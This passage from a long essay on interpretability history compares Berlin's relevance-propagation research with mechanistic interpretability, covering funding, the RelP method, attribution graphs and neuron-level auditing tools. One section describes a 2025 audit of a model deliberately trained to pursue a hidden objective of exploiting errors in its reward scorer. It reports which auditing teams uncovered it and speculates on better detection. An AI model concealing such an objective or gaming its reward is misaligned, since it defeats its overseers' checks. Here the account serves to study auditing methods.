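- $562,128 over two years to David Bau's group at Northeastern University, which Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* mentions as a follow-up to the 2021 call.

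Together with the Harvard and Leap Labs grants, they come to about $3.3 million, or roughly a seventh of the MATS grant. MATS also covers other parts of safety, including governance, so not all of its money goes to interpretability. Even so, a large share of the philanthropic money was evidently going to people who were still learning the field. Some of Geiger's grant also paid for teaching, through free course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentoring programme.

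The earlier record of the 2021 call also includes people without an institution, such as Kevin Wang. If he is the Kevin Ro Wang who was first author of a well-known study of GPT-2, then the money went to someone who helped set one of the field's standard tests, which uses sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. *RelP* uses this test to compare LRP with attribution patching.

Newcomers to such programmes learn the methods their mentors use, so they can miss LRP without anyone criticising it. Some later become mentors or evaluate grants, and they recognise a good proposal partly by its resemblance to work they know. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a direct version of this, in which participants can work with the funder's staff, help to process proposals and write a section of a future call. One of the mentors, Jake Mendel, makes technical grants for the funder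 and was formerly a researcher at Apollo Research. Writing a section of a call usually takes a lot of reading. A participant who came across LRP in that reading could include it, but one who started from the usual guides probably wouldn't.

The page uses the funder's new name, so it describes an arrangement from late 2025 or later. It doesn't show that the same thing happened in 2022, though the people who trained, hired and funded safety researchers were a small group then too.

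Money could also bring researchers together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, had distributed millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. They cite Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Students were enthusiastic too, and student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals. The funding and the student interest gave established language researchers a reason to call their work mechanistic interpretability and join the discussion.

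The Berlin groups were probably less drawn to philanthropic safety money. They had ministry support for their own institute, and European funders and regulators already responded well to the label XAI. German money may have contributed to the separation mainly by making it unnecessary to look for American money. Researchers who had to compete for their next grant would have had more reason to learn what the philanthropists wanted.

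### One paper, two funders

*RelP* is the best test of the argument because it had both kinds of funding. Its acknowledgement lists the German ministry and MATS, which partly supported the first author, Farnoush Rezaei Jafari. The foundational experiments were done while Rezaei Jafari was in the MATS 8.0 programme.

Rezaei Jafari trained in Berlin before joining MATS. Rezaei Jafari's earlier work with Müller and Grégoire Montavon was about expressing a model's explanation as logical relationships between features. Berlin researchers had published the main LRP rules for transformers that *RelP* uses, some of them in 2022, and Neel Nanda had described attribution patching that same year. The rules and attribution patching had therefore been available for about three years before anyone combined them as *RelP* does.

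The ministry's money could have paid for the work earlier, but people who knew LRP's rules lacked contact with people who used patching every day. MATS is designed to bring such people together, and it probably did so here, since Nanda became a co-author.

MATS supplied money and contacts at the same time, so it's unclear from this example which made the difference. But the example counts against the idea that the funders' aims kept people apart. The ministry didn't insist on an explanation for users, and MATS, a programme built around the dangers of AI, accepted a researcher who brought a method from XAI. The introduction required only one training place for a Berlin researcher, which cost very little compared with the $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned to spend in five months. If a funder had noticed the gap in 2022, it could have paid for the same introduction then.

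## What safety researchers missed in relevance propagation

One training place for a Berlin researcher was enough to combine LRP with patching, so safety research may have lost a lot in the years when nobody brought the two fields together. This kind of loss is easy to exaggerate, since every neglected method looks valuable to the people who developed it. The best evidence would be a later case where somebody used LRP on a problem that safety researchers were already working on and got a better measured result than their existing tools gave. If nobody has tried this, the loss is a conjecture, however plausible. And if safety researchers worked out the same idea for themselves, they lost little apart from time.

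Safety researchers most clearly missed out on what relevance-propagation research had learned about transformers. On a plain ReLU network, LRP's basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, so anyone who already used gradients had little to gain from it. But in a transformer, gradients give misleading attributions, in ways that the Berlin groups understood by 2022.

### How gradients fail in a transformer

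In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues proved that gradient times input breaks conservation in a transformer's layer normalisation and attention heads. Most of them worked at TU Berlin and BIFOLD, and the others at Tel Aviv University.

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, keeps activations in a manageable range. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε added to the variance so that it never divides by zero. Ali and colleagues derived how much relevance survives the trip back through this step:

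surviving share = 1 − Var / (ε + Var)

Var is the variance of the input activations. With a variance of 4 and an ε of 0.00001, the share of relevance that remains is 1 − 4/4.00001, or about 2.5 millionths, so almost all of it disappears.

Relevance computed as gradient times input disappears at LayerNorm because the layer cancels changes of scale. If all the inputs double, their standard deviation doubles too, and the outputs stay the same. The sum of gradient times input over all inputs measures how the score responds when they all grow in proportion. With LayerNorm the score hardly responds, so the sum is close to zero.

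Suppose the inputs are 5 and 1. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 2, so the outputs are 1 and −1. If the score is three times the first output plus the second, it equals 2. Raising the first input from 5 to 6 leaves the outputs at 1 and −1, so the gradient is practically zero and neither input gets any credit. But the score does depend on the inputs, because swapping them changes it from 2 to −2.

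Ali and colleagues solve this by treating the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. With the standard deviation fixed at 2, the score in the example is half the difference between the inputs. The gradients are then 0.5 and −0.5, and the relevances are 2.5 and −0.5, which add up to 2 as conservation requires.

Attention heads have a different problem. At each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to each word and adds up the words' contents in those proportions. A word can therefore affect the result through both its content and the weights, and the gradient includes both effects. Suppose a head gives each word a weight of one tenth of its content. A word with content 3 gets a weight of 0.3 and contributes 0.9. Because the weight grows with the content, gradient times input gives 1.8, twice the actual contribution. Real attention weights follow a more complicated formula,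 and Ali and colleagues show that the error depends on how strongly the weights' underlying scores vary with the contents, so some heads get too much relevance and others too little.

Again they treat the troublesome quantity, here the attention weights, as constant, which researchers often call freezing. Freezing changes only the relevance calculation, not the model's answer. In PyTorch, which most researchers use, it requires calling the function `detach` in each attention head and each LayerNorm, then computing gradient times input as usual. This takes no longer than computing the plain gradient, and usually slightly less time.

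Ali and colleagues tested the repaired method on film reviews, tweets, handwritten digits and molecules, and it beat existing methods on most tasks. A safety researcher who found their 2022 paper would still have had some work to do before using the method on language models. According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations did not apply LRP's rules to the activation functions in the MLP blocks, the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers, and the first complete version for a transformer came in 2023.

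### The same step in Anthropic's attribution graphs

In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues froze the same two quantities, the attention weights and the normalisation denominators, in their attribution graphs, which show how sparse features lead to a model's next word. The features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. When they draw a graph for a prompt, they hold both quantities at their values on that prompt. This makes the path from one feature to the next linear, so each connection has a definite strength.

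One prompt introduces the made-up National Digital Analytics Group and stops after "N", the first letter of its acronym. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for saying its word's first letter, and the paths meet in features for saying "DAG".

Ameisen and colleagues credit the freezing of attention to the 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues, which appeared before Ali and colleagues' paper. So the mechanistic community had its own source, at least for attention. The Berlin groups had an older source. Arras and colleagues explain that the rule for attention weights is the same as one proposed in 2017 for recurrent networks, the models language researchers used before transformers.

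The two sides used the same few lines of code for different reasons. Ali and colleagues wanted total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to avoid dividing credit in a nonlinear system, which they describe as "somewhat fraught" even with the most principled methods. They decided against approaches including saliency maps, integrated gradients and Shapley values. The repaired version of LRP avoids much of this difficulty in the same way, but it still has to propagate relevance through the MLP blocks' activation functions, which the transcoder can bypass.

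In both fields, freezing the attention weights also hides why a head attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", which the model correctly follows with "Sally". Their graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not that the head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. They found many prompts on which this gap makes the graph "essentially useless". Ali and colleagues' method likewise assigns no relevance to whatever made the head attend to a word.

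Attribution graphs are therefore poor evidence that safety researchers lost anything by missing relevance propagation. Anthropic's researchers reached the freezing step without any visible help from the LRP researchers in Berlin, and the step has since become routine. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same detach function to freeze the same quantities, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also holds them constant. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explicitly uses LRP to compute the connections in an attribution graph, and speeds up the calculation by tracing relevance back from many hidden states at once.

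### Relevance patching

The loss is easier to see in attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by an ordinary gradient, with nothing frozen. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues developed relevance patching (RelP), which keeps the difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP.

In the LayerNorm example, suppose the inputs change from 5 and 1 to 2 and 4. The outputs flip to −1 and 1 and the score falls from 2 to −2, so the true effect is −4. Attribution patching uses the original gradient, which is practically zero, and predicts no effect. Freezing the denominator gives gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 and an estimate of −3, which has the right sign and roughly the right size. A real LayerNorm normalizes hundreds or thousands of activations together, so its gradient keeps more information, but it is distorted in the same way.

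RelP uses Ali and colleagues' rules for LayerNorm and attention, and two more for the other nonlinear parts of modern transformers:

- **Activation functions.** Functions such as GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, multiply each input by a factor that itself depends on the input. RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- **Gates.** Some models multiply two activations together. RelP gives each of them half of the product's relevance, because the plain gradient would count the product twice.

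Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this on the task of working out who receives an object, as in the sentences about Anna and Ben. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles. On eight models, from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Qwen2 with 7 billion, they measured the true effects by activation patching and calculated how closely the estimates correlated with them. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates follow the true effects perfectly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

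For the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching reached a correlation of 0.006, about as good as guessing, while RelP reached 0.956. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose this example for their abstract, so it probably isn't typical, but RelP did better on all eight models. The gains were also large in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. They were smaller for the outputs of attention layers, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that a more careful choice of rules might help.

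This meets the standard for a loss because the task and the measure of success both came from mechanistic interpretability, and a tool from Berlin improved the result without extra model runs. When Neel Nanda introduced attribution patching in 2022, he suggested that it failed in the residual stream largely because of LayerNorm. Ali and colleagues published a remedy for LayerNorm's effect on gradients that same year. So for three years, relevance-propagation researchers had a remedy for a problem that mechanistic interpretability researchers had identified.

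Checking the most promising estimates by actual patching would not have made up for this. It would have ruled out components that only looked important, but missed important ones whose estimates were too low to be checked. With a correlation near zero, there could be many of those.

The size of the loss is harder to judge. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with the original form of attribution patching on this task, not with AtP*, an improved version that Nanda and others published in 2024. Mechanistic researchers had also begun to use integrated gradients, which are more accurate than attribution patching but require more computation because they need the gradient at several steps.

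In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients at finding circuits of sparse features for subject-verb agreement in the smallest Pythia model. They judged each circuit by replacing every activation outside it with its average and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. The two methods did about equally well with the full set of features, and RelP did somewhat better with plain neurons. RelP needed only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten steps. Safety researchers with enough compute for those steps were therefore mainly missing a faster method.

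RelP also requires someone to choose suitable rules for each type of model, whereas gradients work on any model without them. The tests used small and medium-sized models, matched pairs of prompts and single-word answers. It was still unknown whether RelP helps with long, free-form answers, where a safety auditor would most need it.

### Smaller circuits in a larger model

A safety-motivated group soon also used RelP to trace circuits through a model's own neurons, without first training sparse autoencoders or transcoders (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). The group worked at Stanford and at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI. They had developed the same method at the same time as the Berlin project and adopted that project's name for it. They cite Ali and colleagues for the idea of replacing nonlinear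 parts with linear ones, and credit LRP with the rule that divides relevance equally at gates.

Earlier work had suggested that neurons make poor building blocks. In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' experiment, about 100 sparse features accounted for most of the small model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong part of the MLP block. Those comparisons used the block's output, which mixes the neurons' activations together, instead of the activations themselves. Switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, an improvement that did not depend on LRP.

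With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse features. RelP, which uses LRP, closed that gap. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's behaviour on the verb task, and removing them destroyed almost all of it. RelP beat integrated gradients in nearly every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten. It helped only slightly with sparse features from MLP outputs, and not at all with those from the residual stream. Arora and colleagues also report that RelP was the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests for finding circuits.

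A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, so Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons, ranked the connections between them, and kept only the strongest. When they ranked with RelP, keeping a tenth of the candidate connections preserved more than 80% of the model's performance. The best version counted only the direct effects of one neuron on another, not those that passed through other neurons.

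The researchers then repeated one of Anthropic's best-known examples, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP picked out 257 neurons for this question. The researchers selected 23 of them by hand, and these fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with transcoders in a different model, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

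Tracing neurons with RelP could save considerable compute because it doesn't require training a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 9 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues complain that Anthropic's team did not report what its tracing method would have found with raw neurons, though the team had said it expected graphs of raw neurons to be useful too.

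Part of the later work on sparse features may therefore have been avoidable, but these results cover only a few short tasks and do not show how much. Even the reduced circuits contain too many neurons for a person to understand easily, and Arora and colleagues needed automatic descriptions of the neurons to make sense of them. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand. A sparse feature that stands for one concept could still be worth the extra effort when an auditor has to read the result.

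### Relevance through the attention weights

Neither RelP nor the attribution graphs explain why an attention head attends to particular tokens. *AttnLRP* (2024), also from the Berlin groups, had already tried to explain this. It presents its method as the first to assign relevance faithfully throughout a transformer, to internal activations as well as inputs, using about as much computation as one backward pass. Its tests included the language models Llama 2 and Mixtral.

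AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the contents of the words and the attention weights, rather than freezing the weights. It then passes the weights' half back to the queries and keys that determined them. The queries represent the information sought at the current position, and the keys represent the information available from each word. In the Aunt Sally example, some relevance could then reach the earlier "Aunt" that made the head attend to "Sally".

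This might have helped Anthropic with the prompts on which its graphs failed. But there is no measured improvement, and there are reasons to doubt that AttnLRP's rules are right. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that these rules violate implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that always give the same output should get the same explanation.

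Their example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A network can compute it by first multiplying 2 by 3 or by first multiplying 3 by 4. AttnLRP halves the relevance at each multiplication, so the order matters:

| order of multiplication | relevance of 2 | relevance of 3 | relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any of the three numbers to zero would reduce the result by 24, whatever the order. This kind of test, called leave-one-out, removes one input at a time and resembles activation patching at the input.

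To see whether the problem arises outside arithmetic, the researchers built two simplified attention networks that recognised handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's explanations for the two should have had a correlation of 1 with each other, but the correlation was only 0.79, and they hardly correlated with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical explanations, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance evidently doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right.

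It isn't obvious that a mechanistic researcher should want implementation invariance, because if two networks compute the same function with different circuits, a good mechanistic explanation should describe them differently. But a difference in the order of multiplication is a weak reason to explain two networks differently, since programmers choose that order for convenience and it reveals nothing about what the network learned.

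The critique favours Ali and colleagues' rule of holding the attention weights fixed. You and colleagues compared both versions of LRP with leave-one-out on BERT, an older language model. For short film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 with frozen weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. For longer reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in the early ones. RelP also freezes the attention weights. It halves relevance at gates, but a gate multiplies only two activations, so the order of multiplication doesn't matter there.

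Other tests point the other way. Arras and colleagues collected about 29,000 sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They then checked how often the verb's subject was among the two words or word pieces with the highest relevance:

| model | gradient times input | LRP with frozen attention | AttnLRP | random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
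| GPT-2 small | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.24 |

Of these, AttnLRP did best on BERT and Llama, and the frozen version did best on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between model families. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit, a method from outside Berlin that also freezes attention and normalisation, beat them all. The test scores explanations on the assumption that a model relies on the grammatical subject of the sentence, so it may penalise an explanation that correctly shows a model using some other clue.

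For safety researchers, the results in the gradient times input column matter more than the choice between the two kinds of LRP. That method did no better than chance on GPT-2 small, the model used in much early mechanistic work. In February 2025 Arras and colleagues suggested that methods like theirs might also be better than gradients at finding the components behind a behaviour, and RelP confirmed this later that year.

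### Sorting heatmaps to find a cheat

The Berlin groups also had a way to search for flaws that nobody suspected. Their 2019 study in *Nature Communications* took its name from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues wanted to know whether image classifiers also reached correct answers through irrelevant cues.

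Because looking through thousands of heatmaps by hand would have taken too long, researchers computed an LRP heatmap for each picture of a given class, shrank the heatmaps to a common size and grouped them with a clustering algorithm. A person then only had to look at a few examples from each group. For the horse classifier, the heatmaps in some groups highlighted horses with their riders, and those in another highlighted the hurdles found at riding events. In other groups, they highlighted a copyright tag near the edge of the picture.

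Roughly a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag in both the training and test data, so the test score didn't reveal that the classifier relied on it. The researchers confirmed this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier often failed to recognize the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, it classified the picture as a horse.

This method answers part of the objection that an auditor has to know which picture to explain, because it goes through every picture in a collection and reports the unusual patterns. It can still find only flaws that affect some picture in the collection. In Olah's auditing game, where the model labels a picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle, the method would fail unless the auditor happened to have pictures with both animals.

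Researchers now audit language models for problems less visible than a copyright tag. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. They had access to its weights and training data, and their methods included using sparse autoencoders, searching the data and questioning the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

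| | Clever Hans study | hidden-objective audit |
|---|---|---|
| origin of the flaw | an accident in the data | deliberate training |
| what the auditors looked for | any unusual pattern of relevance | an objective they knew to exist |
| evidence | groups of similar heatmaps | features, training data and the model's answers |
| check | changing the pictures | comparison with what the trainers had done |

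The Clever Hans study is the more realistic of the two in one respect, since nobody had planted the flaw or told the researchers about it. But its method is hard to apply to language models. The copyright tag was in much the same place in many pictures, so heatmaps that marked it looked alike, whereas a hidden objective can affect different words at different points in a conversation. An auditor could instead group answers by the relevance of a model's neurons or sparse features, which do not depend on the position of a word. Answers driven by the hidden objective might then fall into the same group even if they were about different subjects.

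RelP and similar methods would supply the relevances for such a search. The search might have helped a team find the hidden objective sooner, or helped the team that failed, but this is conjecture. It would have been fairly easy to test, because the earlier audit had a known answer and several methods to compare against.

### Attention heads and concepts

Language researchers had used LRP to study a transformer before the Circuits articles appeared. In 2019 Elena Voita and colleagues, from outside the Berlin groups, used it to rank a translation model's attention heads by their contribution to the output. Only a few heads in each layer mattered much, and these often had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation or picking out rare words. Using a separate pruning method, the researchers removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part of the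 model that reads the source sentence, and the translations became only slightly worse.

When the Circuits researchers began to study attention heads in 2021, an earlier study had already used LRP to find the heads worth studying. However, it used an early form of LRP that predated Ali and colleagues' corrections. LRP also would not necessarily have found induction heads any faster, since Elhage and colleagues were working with models small enough that they could examine every head.

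Concept relevance propagation, which Berlin researchers published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, comes closer to what circuits researchers wanted. An ordinary heatmap combines all the reasons for a decision. This method lets relevance pass only through a chosen neuron, so the heatmap shows what that neuron contributed. In the two-layer network from the first section, the two inputs have total relevances of 10 and −3. If relevance may pass only through neuron A, they get 12 and −2. The difference comes from neuron B, through which the first input has a relevance of −2 that the total conceals.

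Researchers, including those in mechanistic interpretability, usually find out what a neuron stands for by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. Concept relevance propagation instead collects the inputs on which the neuron contributed most to the model's decision. For example, a neuron may respond strongly to both fur and grass, while the network uses it only to recognise animals. The most strongly activating pictures might then include many lawns, and the most relevant ones would mostly show animals. An auditor who wants to know what the neuron does in the model would learn more from the second set. But no published audit has used descriptions of this kind to discover something that the usual ones had missed.

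## What relevance-propagation researchers missed in safety work

As with the safety researchers, an idea counts as a loss for the Berlin groups only if borrowing it later gave a better result or exposed a mistake. Three ideas from safety research reached Berlin late: changing activations inside a model to test explanations, expecting one neuron to have several meanings, and studying language models that might deceive people.

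### Testing neurons as well as pixels

Deleting the pixels that a heatmap marks shows whether those pixels affect the output, but not which neurons are responsible. In the two-layer network from the first section, with inputs of 2 and 1, setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 7 to 0. That input feeds both neurons, so the deletion measures only their combined effect. If neuron A alone is set to zero, the output falls to 0. If B alone is set to zero, the output rises to 10, which shows that B was lowering it.

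This confirms LRP's relevance of −3 for B exactly. LRP's relevance of 10 for A has the right sign but is too large, again because of the ReLU.

Berlin researchers had altered the insides of networks before. By 2022 Anders, Samek, Müller and others had used LRP to find that a classifier relied on irrelevant cues, then edited its activations to remove that reliance. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning by Explaining Revisited*, used attribution to decide which parts of image models to cut out. They did this to repair or shrink networks, whereas safety researchers intervened mainly to find out whether an explanation was true.

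SemanticLens is a good example of what such a test adds. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool makes an image model's neurons searchable. For each neuron, it collects the pictures that activate the neuron most, crops them to the relevant part with concept relevance propagation, and passes the crops to CLIP or a similar model, which turns each crop into a list of numbers. The average of these lists represents the neuron's meaning. CLIP represents text in the same form, so a user can type "watermark" and find the neurons closest in meaning. Relevance then shows how much those neurons contribute to the model's decisions.

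The researchers applied the tool to a ResNet50 image classifier and found that the class "ox" depended partly on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. They generated pictures that had all three but no ox, and "ox" was among the model's top five guesses for more than half. They also examined 26 classes and found that every one relied on some spurious or background feature. For instance, a neuron for dark-skinned people contributed to "steel drum".

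Fraunhofer HHI (2025) announced that the method works without human intervention. This is true for neurons that match a concept someone thought to look for. But the palm-tree neuron at first matched none of the listed concepts, and the researchers identified it by looking at its pictures.

They also tested a skin cancer model, where the intervention showed something that relevance alone would not have shown. They found 40 neurons, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer, that responded to rulers, plasters, reddish skin and similar distractions. Relevance confirmed that the model was using such neurons, so they removed all 40. Accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, but distractions still affected the model almost as much as before. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on pictures without melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining the model on pictures with artificial distractions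 helped much.

Some of red skin's influence probably ran through neurons that the tool had labelled as something else. An auditor who had stopped at the relevance scores might have missed these and concluded that the 40 neurons were the whole problem.

### When a neuron has two meanings

Suppose the last layer of a melanoma model has two neurons. A ragged border, which is a real warning sign, adds its full strength to the first neuron. A ruler next to the mole adds 0.6 of its strength to the first neuron and 0.8 to the second. The melanoma score is the first neuron's activation minus 0.75 times the second's.

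In a photograph with a border of strength 2 and a ruler of strength 5, the first neuron's activation is 2 + 3 = 5 and the second's is 4. The score is 5 − 3 = 2. It can be divided in two ways:

| divided by neuron | | divided by feature | |
|---|---|---|---|
| first neuron | 5 | ragged border | 2 |
| second neuron | −3 | ruler | 0 |
| sum | 2 | sum | 2 |

The ruler raises the score by 3 through the first neuron and lowers it by 3 through the second, so it has no net effect. LRP still assigns the first neuron a relevance of 5. If the pictures that activate this neuron most strongly show rulers, an auditor will conclude that the model relies on rulers. Switching the neuron off would seem to confirm this, since the score would drop from 2 to −3. Interventions on single neurons can therefore mislead in the same way as relevance.

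A perfect sparse autoencoder would rewrite the activations 5 and 4 as a border feature of 2 and a ruler feature of 5. LRP could then propagate the relevance to these features, assigning 2 to the border and 0 to the ruler.

The Berlin groups had their own remedy before Anthropic published its 2023 sparse autoencoder results. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) describes an extra layer that rotates the activations into new directions at right angles to each other, then rotates them back. This leaves the model's output unchanged but lets relevance flow through the new directions instead of the neurons. An optimisation procedure chooses the directions to capture as much relevance as possible.

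In the melanoma example, one direction could follow the ruler, at (0.6, 0.8), and the other could be perpendicular to it, at (0.8, −0.6). The activations are 6.2 along the first direction and 1.6 along the second. A unit step along the first leaves the score unchanged, and a unit step along the second raises it by 1.25. The relevances are therefore 6.2 × 0 = 0 and 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, which is correct.

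Chormai and colleagues used the method to split a network's evidence for "basketball" into four groups of directions, corresponding to the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. They also used it to find and remove reliance on irrelevant cues. Such relevant subspaces have one advantage over a sparse autoencoder, because they concentrate on what the model uses, while a sparse autoencoder has to represent everything in the activations, including objects such as rulers that the model ignores.

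The directions must be at right angles to each other, so two neurons have room for only two. If a third feature, such as body hair, also shared these neurons, at least one direction would have to mix features. Having more features than neurons in this way is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder avoids the limit because its designer can choose any number of features. The Berlin groups had recognised that neurons mix concepts, but their remedy could not handle the more extreme mixing that safety researchers expected.

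Relevance-propagation researchers had also developed higher-order explanations, which assign relevance to combinations of inputs. Suppose a model subtracts 1 from a film review's score only when "not" and "good" occur together. An ordinary heatmap might give each word −0.5, as if each lowered the score on its own. A second-order explanation assigns −1 to the pair. Higher-order explanations were at most a partial substitute for circuits, because they cover interactions between inputs, while a circuit shows how components inside the model interact.

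### Sparse features in Berlin

In January 2025 the SemanticLens paper noted that the method would also work on sparse autoencoders but left this for later. By May, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues had trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on CLIP (*From What to How*, 2025). They found hundreds of features that influenced CLIP's decisions in unexpected ways, many of them connected with ambiguous words, compound nouns or writing in the picture.

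To measure each feature's influence, the Berlin researchers used attribution patching with a replacement value of zero. They note that this resembles gradient times input, which Shrikumar and colleagues had linked to LRP nine years earlier. The idea had passed from attribution research into mechanistic interpretability, and then returned to Berlin under a new name.

The standard of success had also changed. Because CLIP normalises the activations of its last layer, attributions computed this way add up to roughly zero instead of to the score. LRP's inventors would have considered this lack of conservation a serious fault. But Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues didn't need conservation, because they wanted to know how the score would change without a given feature, and they checked by switching features off.

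Berlin researchers could have tried this in 2023, because LRP assigns relevance to any layer, including one that an autoencoder adds. It's less clear how much they lost by waiting, since sparse autoencoders have had mixed success. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the autoencoders failed to reproduce 6% of the variation in a small Gemma model's activations in the first layer and 53% in a later one. Arora and colleagues add that one concept often splits across several features and that methods trained on labelled examples often do better. They also got equally small circuits from ordinary neurons. By waiting until 2025, the Berlin group missed some discoveries but also avoided building much of its work on a tool with these weaknesses.

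### Letting people change the features

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) added sliders to SemanticLens to combine sparse features with interventions. The tool ranks CLIP's features by their attribution for one prediction. A user can then switch a feature off, double it or choose any value in between, and see how the prediction changes. Changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour is called activation steering.

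Eight machine learning researchers and engineers, seven of them new to steering, used the tool to investigate two faults in CLIP. The model misidentified an object when there was writing in the picture, and it predicted a lower-status job when a woman replaced a man. For each fault, the participants first saw only the attributions and later got the sliders.

With attributions alone, all eight participants looked for features that seemed connected to the wrong answer. Once they could steer the model with the sliders, they all tested at least one such connection, usually by switching off a suspicious feature, and they all corrected both faults. One participant corrected the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising what was wrong. Before steering, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations, saying they looked plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the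 model had responded to their changes.

The study was small, and the faults were easy to see, as one participant complained. It had no comparison group, and everybody used the sliders second, so practice may explain part of the change. Correcting the answer for one picture also doesn't correct the model. Labarta and colleagues mention earlier work in which only about 10–15% of CLIP's sparse features could be steered meaningfully.

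Even so, the experiment addresses an old weakness of heatmaps, that people find them convincing whether or not they are right. Researchers were already steering language models and had sparse features available in 2023, so a version of this study would have been possible by about 2024. A version with single neurons could have come even earlier.

### From classifiers to language models

The Berlin groups explained text classifiers early and had propagation rules for transformers by 2022, but they were slower to look for the parts of a language model that carry out a task. In *Inspecting AI Like Engineers*, a 2025 talk about SemanticLens, Samek still listed understanding language models at the component level as a next step.

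Samek's group published one attempt that June. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used LRP to score a model's weights and neurons on a set of example texts and then removed some of them. The choice of texts and of what to remove determined the purpose:

- **Compression.** With general texts, they removed the half of the weights with the lowest scores from three models of the Llama family. Wanda, a standard method that looks only at the size of weights and activations, did slightly better on most measures.
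- **Finding circuits.** With sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, they looked for the smallest part of OPT, a model with 125 million parameters, that could still do the task. LRP found smaller circuits than plain gradients did, and at each method's best setting it also beat Wanda.
- **Correction.** They compared relevance on 93 prompts that had produced very toxic answers with relevance on ordinary text. Then they removed the 100 neurons that mattered most for the toxic answers and least for the rest. On average the answers became less toxic, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. A similar procedure reduced repetitive answers.

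The result on circuits meets the standard for a loss. LRP did better than gradients on a task that came from safety research. Both the task and the LRP rules for transformers had existed since 2022, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) had shown that attribution could find circuits. The Berlin groups could have joined that work about two years earlier, when they had fewer competitors. By 2026 their advantage was less clear. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), AttnLRP performed much like other gradient-based methods, and methods that learn which components to keep did better on some tasks.

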